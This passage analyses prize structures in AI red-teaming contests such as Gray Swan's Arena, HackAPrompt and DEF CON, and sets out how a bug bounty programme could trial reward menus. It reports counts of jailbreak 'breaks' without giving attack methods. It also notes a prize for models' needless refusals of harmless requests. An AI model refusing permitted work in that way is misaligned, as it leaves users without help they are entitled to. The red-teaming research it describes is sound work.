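Suppose a quick contestant and a patient one each have 20 free hours, which they value at $100. In that time, the quick one could make 60 "breaks" (Gray Swan's word for successful attacks) on easy targets, or have a 20% chance of breaking one hard target. The patient one could make 25 easy breaks, or have a 70% chance of breaking the hard target.

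| Prize | Quick contestant | Patient contestant | What the organiser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 for the first break of the hard target | Stays out, since 20% of $300 is only $60 | Tries it, since 70% of $300 is $210 | A 70% chance of the hard break |
| $5 for every break | Makes 60 easy breaks for $300 | Makes 25 easy breaks for $125 | 85 easy breaks |
| $400 for the most breaks | Competes and wins $400 | Stays out, expecting to lose | Up to 60 easy breaks |

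The last figure is a maximum because a contestant with no serious rival can win with far fewer breaks. Prizes for lower ranks would give the patient contestant a reason to take part.

If the organiser pays $300 for the hard target plus $5 for every break, the patient contestant works on the hard target and the quick contestant works on the easy ones. This costs about $510 on average. Adding the $400 rank prize would raise the cost to about $910 without changing what either contestant does, unless the title itself makes them work harder.

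The 2025 contest with UK AISI used all three kinds of prize. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* sets out the rules.

| Prize | Total | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | $86,000 | People with the most breaks, down to 100th place overall |
| Number of breaks | $45,000 | Everyone with a qualifying break, in proportion to their breaks |
| First break | $25,800 | $300 for the first person to break every target in a weekly round on a given model |
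| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to make a break |

The $45,000 came in three pools of $15,000. Each pool was split equally among the breaks made in its period, so a break earned $5 if there were 3,000 of them and $1 if there were 15,000. Fixed pools protect the sponsor from the rising costs a bounty programme faces when it receives many valid reports, but contestants can't know in advance what a break will earn. Anyone whose prizes totalled less than $100 had to carry the money over to a later contest.

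Only 161 people won cash, roughly 8% of those who took part. The winnings Gray Swan (2025) lists for the ten highest-ranked contestants add up to about $53,700, or 31% of the prize money. The person in fourth place earned the most, $9,262, while the overall winner earned $7,332, of which only $2,000 was for coming first. The leaders therefore earned more from the smaller prizes than from their final rank.

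The top five contestants all finished with 924 breaks. That equals the contest's 44 targets multiplied by 21 of its 22 models, so they had probably broken almost everything that counted. Gray Swan ranked them by speed. An employer can learn from a ranking like this that all five were very good, but not much about which of them could find something new.

### How contestants respond to the rules

HackAPrompt gives the clearest sign that contestants respond to the scoring. Contestants could attack any of three models, and the organisers expected most to choose GPT-3, which was the default and had fewer defences than ChatGPT. But the organisers doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and offered the separate $2,000 prize for the best entry against FlanT5-XXL, an openly available model. In the practice area, 49% of prompts went to ChatGPT, 41% to FlanT5-XXL and 10% to GPT-3. Schulhoff and colleagues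 attribute this to the bonus and the prize, though some contestants also found FlanT5-XXL easier to exploit.

Shorter prompts also scored higher. In the organisers' example, a prompt of 500 tokens (words or word fragments) that beats ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 scores 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000. Cutting the prompt to 100 tokens would add 2,400 points, while the doubling for beating ChatGPT is worth 28,500. Length could therefore decide the result only between teams that had beaten the same challenges on the same models. Even so, prompts became shorter near the deadline as teams refined entries that already worked.

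During the first day of the 2024 event at DEF CON, the judges introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single example and a $500 bounty for evidence of a systematic failure. The $50 bounty was too easy to earn. According to McGregor and colleagues, it "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that people could mass-produce. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

The change annoyed one security engineer, who nevertheless earned $2,350 in total, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments, and would not have produced the better reports without the stricter rule. They recommend recognising small findings but limiting how many can earn money.

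The winner of the prize for the best single submission describes a similar experience in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The winner submitted a report with eight examples of the system giving false legal information, and the judges replied that it was close to earning the higher bounty but needed 20 examples. The winner added 12 more, and the finished report led the Allen Institute to add a warning to the system's documentation.

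The winner describes the motivation as both monetary and interpersonal, so the judges' advice may have mattered as much as the money. These are also two successful contestants out of 495, and others may have given up when the rules changed.

Paying for the number of successes can also produce many copies of one idea. Under Gray Swan's 2025 rules, each person could be paid only once for breaking a given target on a given model, but they could reuse the same attack on other targets or models. In the late-2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Such an attack is valuable because it reveals a widespread weakness, but counting it as 63 successes overstates how much the person discovered.

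Repeated attacks may also be less useful for improving a model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers trained the same model separately on each collection, then tested both versions on 40 difficult tasks with attacks that were not in the training data. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks and the other failed 11. The researchers partly blame repetition for the difference, and built a tool that earns extra reward for finding new techniques. The test was small and involved no human contestants, but people paid for every success have a similar reason to repeat themselves.

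Contests could reward novelty directly. In Gray Swan's 2025 rules, only the prize for needless refusals required one person's entries to be meaningfully different from each other. For a small contest later that year, described in Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, the company offered four $250 prizes for qualities such as elegance and creativity, and told contestants that speed would not matter. But judging creativity takes people's time, so it would be hard to do for tens of thousands of successful entries.

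### Comparing the two DEF CON events

Participation at DEF CON fell by 78% between 2023 and 2024, after the organisers replaced a graphics card for the winners with cash bounties. The tasks and judging also changed, so the drop is not evidence that cash discouraged people from taking part.

In 2023, each person had 50 minutes to attempt 21 set tasks on models from eight companies. In 2024, contestants had two days to examine one system and show that it did not perform as documented. The 2023 event produced about 7.6 conversations per person and the 2024 event about 0.4 reports per person, but each report had to make an argument and support it with evidence. The judges returned most reports at the first check, usually because the report showed one example of a known kind of failure instead of a systematic flaw. Requiring that much evidence would have reduced the number of entries whatever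 the prize.

The rule change during the 2024 event is more informative because the system, the judges and most of the contestants stayed the same. But contestants also learned from the judges overnight, so even the rule change can't isolate the effect of money.

Gray Swan says its first contest, in autumn 2024, offered $40,000 and attracted 631 people who made 100,000 attempts. Participation roughly tripled in spring 2025, when the prizes rose to $171,800. It fell to 464 when they went back to $40,000. Larger prizes probably helped attract people, but the contests also differed in length, difficulty and publicity. Those 464 people averaged about 585 attempts each, compared with about 158 in the first contest, so a contest can attract fewer people and still get more attempts.

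### Who gets the non-cash rewards

| Reward | Contest or platform | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship of the research paper | HackAPrompt | Four winning contestants |
| Textbook | HackAPrompt | First 25 teams |
| Fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI | Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | Top ten contestants |
| Invitations to real-world testing work | Relaunched Arena, 2026 | Top performers |
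| Training certificates | Relaunched Arena, 2026 | People learning to red-team |
| Points, a global ranking and a public profile | Gray Swan's weekly challenges | Anyone who makes a break |

The most valuable non-cash rewards go to people who are also likely to win cash. These rewards are bundled with cash prizes and do little for the many contestants who finish lower down. The weekly challenges in Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* reach more people, because every successful attack earns ten points and adds to a profile that employers can see. Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, offers no cash in its warm-up contest *Spill the Toolbox*, where the only prize is first place on the leaderboard.

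Job leads matter more to some people than to others. According to Kahn, the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. An interview at a security company might mean little to an established lawyer but a great deal to a student. Invitations to private testing could appeal to both because they lead to further work, but they also bring new restrictions. For example, Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle*, a contest with $100,000 in prizes, offers its best performers the chance to work on projects under a non-disclosure agreement.

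Contestants in Gray Swan's public Arena have more freedom to publish than participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes, which forbid publication without permission. Gray Swan's 2025 rules required contestants to keep successful attacks private only until 30 days after the contest.

Contest data mostly goes to AI companies and governments. After the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full set to UK AISI and its US counterpart. It publicly released 95 attacks on one openly available model, none of which worked on the companies' closed models. The 2023 DEF CON organisers shared their data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, according to *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023). HackAPrompt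 published its whole dataset, but the prompts from the practice area were anonymous, so the people who wrote them got no credit from publication.

### Choosing a target but not a reward

None of these contests let participants choose between cash and a non-cash reward. Contestants could choose which prizes to pursue, as with the menus of harder and easier targets. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, they could race for the first-break prizes, collect as many breaks as possible or look for needless refusals. All three paid cash, and contestants could try for more than one.

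The job interviews come closest to offering a choice, because Gray Swan offered them to the top ten contestants "if interested". Those who declined got no extra money, so even a record of who accepted would not show how many would have given up some of their winnings for an interview.

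## How a bounty programme could test a reward menu

A bounty programme could test a reward menu by offering it to randomly chosen contributors and assigning rewards to the others. Medical researchers developed a suitable design, the doubly randomised preference trial, because patients often prefer one treatment, and getting it may affect how well they do.

In a bounty programme, it would work like this:

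1. The programme randomly places each contributor in a choice group or an assigned group.
2. People in the choice group pick either cash or recognition, such as public credit. The programme randomly gives each person in the assigned group one or the other.
3. Everyone learns their reward before they start looking for flaws, and the programme compares the reports they send.

Because the first step is random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who prefer recognition, so the programme can compare people who got to choose with similar people who did not.

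Two-stage randomized preference trials are fairly rare even in medicine. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* (Chen and Wang, 2023) found only six in mental health and addiction. About 18% of patients in the choice groups dropped out, compared with 29% in the assigned groups. The benefit of getting a preferred treatment ranged from almost nothing to 0.57 standard deviations, so these trials don't help much in predicting how much bug hunters would benefit from getting a preferred reward.

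### A worked example

In this invented example, every contributor sends one report, and those who can choose take the reward they prefer. The last two columns show the share of reports that are good.

| | Share of contributors | Good reports if given cash | Good reports if given recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer cash | 80% | 16% | 8% |
| Prefer recognition | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The three offers would then produce these results:

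- Cash for everyone: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 20 = 16.8%
- Recognition for everyone: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.4%
- A menu: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 30 = 18.8%

| Effect | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of recognition | 16.8% with 12.4% | 4.4 points |
| A menu instead of cash for everyone | 18.8% with 16.8% | 2.0 points |
| Sorting | 18.8% with 15.9% | 2.9 points |

The 15.9% is what the programme would get by giving cash to a random 80% of people and recognition to the rest (0.8 × 16.8 + 0.2 × 12.4). With the menu, the mix of rewards is the same, but each person gets the one they chose.

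Comparing people within the choice group would be misleading, because in this example the people who prefer recognition write better reports whichever reward they get. Those who pick recognition send good reports 30% of the time, and those who pick cash 16%. A manager who therefore gave everyone recognition would lower the overall rate from 16.8% to 12.4%.

In *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (2017), Walter, Turner and colleagues call this difference between people the selection effect. Averaged over both rewards, it is 13 points here (25% compared with 12%). Their preference effect, the benefit of getting the reward one prefers, is 8 points for people who prefer cash and 10 for those who prefer recognition, or 9 on average.

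The programme can work out these effects without knowing what each person in the assigned group would have chosen. In the choice group, 80% of people pick cash, and 16% of their reports are good. Similar people should also make up 80% of the group assigned cash, so they should contribute 12.8 percentage points (80% of 16%) to that group's 16.8% rate of good reports. The other 4 points must come from the 20% who would have preferred recognition, so 20% of their reports are good when they are assigned cash.

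### If choosing itself changes effort

That calculation assumes that people who pick cash do as well as they would have if the programme had assigned it to them. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, call this the assumption of no design effect. It fails if choosing a reward itself changes how well people do.

Suppose having a choice raises everyone's rate by 2 points, so the choice group reaches 20.8%. The trial would correctly measure the menu's 4-point advantage over cash. But the calculation would put the cash rate for people who prefer recognition at 12%, when it is really 20%. Their gain from getting recognition would appear to be 20 points instead of 10, because the calculation treats the effect of choosing as a benefit of sorting.

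Knox and colleagues suggest asking everyone which option they prefer before the first random assignment. Among people who said they preferred cash, the programme could then compare those who chose it with those who were randomly assigned it. If choosing has no effect, both groups should send good reports 16% of the time. If choosing adds 2 percentage points, the group that chose cash should reach 18%.

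A gap could also appear because people say they want one reward and then pick another. The programme could measure how often this happens in the choice group. To encourage honest answers, it could give people in the assigned group a 60% chance of getting the reward they asked for. Cash would then go mostly to people who wanted it, so the programme would have to compare rewards separately among people with the same stated preference.

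Asking contributors which reward they prefer could affect the results. Walter, Blaha and Esserman (2023), in *Taking a chance*, warn that patients who don't get their preferred treatment may feel resentful and do worse. The question also leads people to compare the rewards side by side, which made non-cash rewards less attractive in Shaffer and Arkes's experiments. A programme could ask the question in a general sign-up survey several weeks before the test, and leave it out for a random quarter of contributors to check whether asking changes the results.

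The survey should let people say they have no preference. Walter and colleagues reanalysed a trial of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding in which 69% of the women in the choice group expressed no preference. The information sheet had invited them to speak up if they felt "strongly", which may have discouraged women with milder preferences from stating them. The trial's researchers assigned the undecided women a treatment at random, and a bounty programme could assign rewards to undecided participants in the same way. Leaving undecided people out of the analysis would bias it, because the assigned group contains such people too.

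### Adding a group that gets both rewards

Many programmes already give cash and public credit together, so a trial should include a group that gets this bundle. Suppose that, when given both rewards, people who prefer cash send good reports 17% of the time and people who prefer recognition do so 32% of the time. The bundle would then reach 20% overall, compared with 18.8% for the menu. A trial without this group would show the menu beating cash, and the programme might adopt the menu even though the bundle would produce more good reports.

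The bundle group could also reveal crowding out. If people who said they preferred recognition did worse with both rewards than with recognition alone, adding the cash would have hurt their work.

When the non-cash reward is expensive, such as extended access to a model, the programme should compare costs as well.

### How many reports the trial would need

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of good reports, the number of independent reports needed in each group is

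n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, at 80%. For the comparison between the menu and cash, the part in square brackets is 0.292 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 5,700.

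| Comparison | Expected rates | Reports needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and recognition | 16.8% and 12.4% | 1,000 |
| Cash and menu | 16.8% and 18.8% | 5,700 |
| Cash and menu, if the menu worked much better | 15% and 20% | 900 |
| Menu and bundle | 18.8% and 20% | 17,000 |

Testing whether cash beats recognition is therefore much easier than testing whether a menu beats cash. Even Google's main programme might be too small for the menu test. If one report in six led to a confirmed bug, the 957 bugs in Wang and colleagues' two years of data would represent about 5,700 reports, enough for only one group. A large platform might manage the trial by combining many companies' programmes. A single company could realistically test only for a large effect.

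These numbers apply only if every report comes from a different person. One person's reports tend to be similar in quality, so a tenth report from the same expert adds less information than a first report from someone new. Rutterford and colleagues multiply the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ to allow for this. In a bounty trial, k would be the number of reports per person. The correlation ρ would be 0 if one person's reports were no more alike in quality than reports from different people, and 1 if each person's reports were all of the same quality.

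With five reports per person and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2. Each group would need about 12,500 reports from 2,500 people.

The number of reports needed rises further if a few people send most of them, as often happens in bounty programmes. The multiplier becomes 1 + [(CV² + 1)k − 1]ρ, where CV is the standard deviation of reports per person divided by the average. If CV is 2, the multiplier is 8.2, and each group would need about 47,000 reports. Rutterford and colleagues note that this formula overstates the number needed for most analyses of individual observations, but a programme would still be unwise to rely on its busiest hunters to reach the total. A simpler approach is to record one result per person, such as whether they sent at least one good report in six months. The original formula then gives the number of people needed.

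Measuring the preference effect is especially hard when nearly everyone wants the same reward. According to a simplified formula from Walter and colleagues, with half the participants in the choice group and nobody undecided, an 80–20 split in preferences requires about 2.9 times as many people as an even split, and a 90–10 split about ten times as many. A programme should run a small pilot to see what people choose. If 95% take the cash, a full trial may not be worth running.

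### What could spoil the trial

Bug hunters talk to each other, and someone who has been promised a mention on a web page may be annoyed to learn that a friend is getting $500. They might work less or ask the friend to submit the report for them. The programme could limit this by choosing rewards of similar value and by telling everyone that it is testing different rewards and assigning them by lottery. It could also give everyone in a team or university the same offer, but people in the same team may produce similar work, so the test would again need more participants. With 20 people per team and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' results, the sample would have to nearly double.

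A more serious danger is that a participant assigned recognition instead of cash keeps a critical flaw secret or sells it elsewhere. The programme could avoid this by paying everyone the normal bounty and testing the menu only on an extra reward, such as a choice between $300 and early access to a model. The results would also be more useful to companies that plan to keep paying cash.

People who dislike their assigned reward may open a second account to try for a better one. Suppose a quarter of the people who prefer cash do this after being assigned recognition, and all of them end up with cash. Even if the programme traced their reports back to the original assignment, the recognition group's rate would rise from 12.4% to 14%, and the measured advantage of cash would fall from 4.4 points to 2.8. The programme should verify each person's identity before assigning a reward, and apply that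 assignment to every account they open. Payment details can help link accounts, but the programme would have to collect them from everyone, including people assigned only recognition.

Reviewers who know the reward may be stricter with reports that earn cash, or more generous to someone who is getting only a thank-you. The menu's expected advantage in the example is 2 points, so accepting one extra borderline report in every 50 would be enough to produce it. The programme should hide the reward and the reporter's name from reviewers, and have other staff handle payment. In a trial of two therapies for 916 US military veterans, *Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy*, central assessors similarly judged symptoms without knowing which therapy each patient had received. Some reporters will mention their reward in the report, so someone should remove such remarks before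 review.

Duplicate reports can make a reward menu look more effective than it is. Suppose the menu makes people search faster, and they report flaws that the cash group would have found a week later. If the programme counts only the first report of each flaw, each of these flaws adds one to the menu group's total and takes one from the cash group's. The company learns of the same number of flaws, only sooner. Reviewers should therefore record whether each duplicate would have counted as a good report if it had arrived first, and the programme should also report the number of different flaws found.

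AI tools will probably improve during the trial, so before-and-after comparisons would be unreliable, as with curl, where the confirmed rate roughly tripled after the project stopped paying. The programme should run all groups at the same time and divide newcomers among them every week, so that better tools help each group about equally. If it has to change its rules, as Google did when it froze part of its open-source programme, it should change them for every group on the same day.

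Even if the groups run at the same time, results from the first month may no longer apply by the sixth, because more people may be happy with recognition as finding flaws gets easier. The programme should therefore report results for each month as well as the total. Better tools can also raise the rates in both groups, making a small difference harder to detect. If the rates rose to 30% and 32%, detecting the 2-point gap would take about 8,400 reports per group instead of 5,700.

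### What to record before it starts

The programme should publish its plan before assigning anyone a reward. The plan should name one main comparison, probably the menu against the programme's current offer, and one main outcome. Otherwise, with four groups and several measures of quality, the programme could easily find a difference by chance and present it as the result. The plan should also set the number of participants and the end date, so that nobody can stop the trial early because the results look good.

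The main outcome should be the number of good reports per person offered each reward, including people who sent nothing, because a menu could raise the share of reports that are good while lowering the number of good reports. People may also leave because they dislike their assigned reward. In the trial that Walter and colleagues reanalysed, 41 women in the assigned group refused to take part after entering the study, compared with five in the choice group.

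The programme should define a good report in terms that reviewers can apply without knowing the reward, and have two reviewers independently grade a sample to check that they agree. It should also record each person's stated preference, past reports and use of AI tools before they learn their reward. Newcomers and veterans probably want different things, so the programme should randomise them separately. *Sample size and power for a stratified doubly randomized preference design* (2016) gives the sample-size calculations for groups whose preferences differ.

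Finally, the programme should decide what result would lead it to adopt the menu. It might require at least two more good reports per 100 people, no fall in the number of serious flaws, and no more than a 10% rise in triage hours per valid finding. If the confidence interval for the change in good reports ran from one fewer to five more per 100 people, the trial would not have shown whether the menu worked, and the programme would need more participants to find out.
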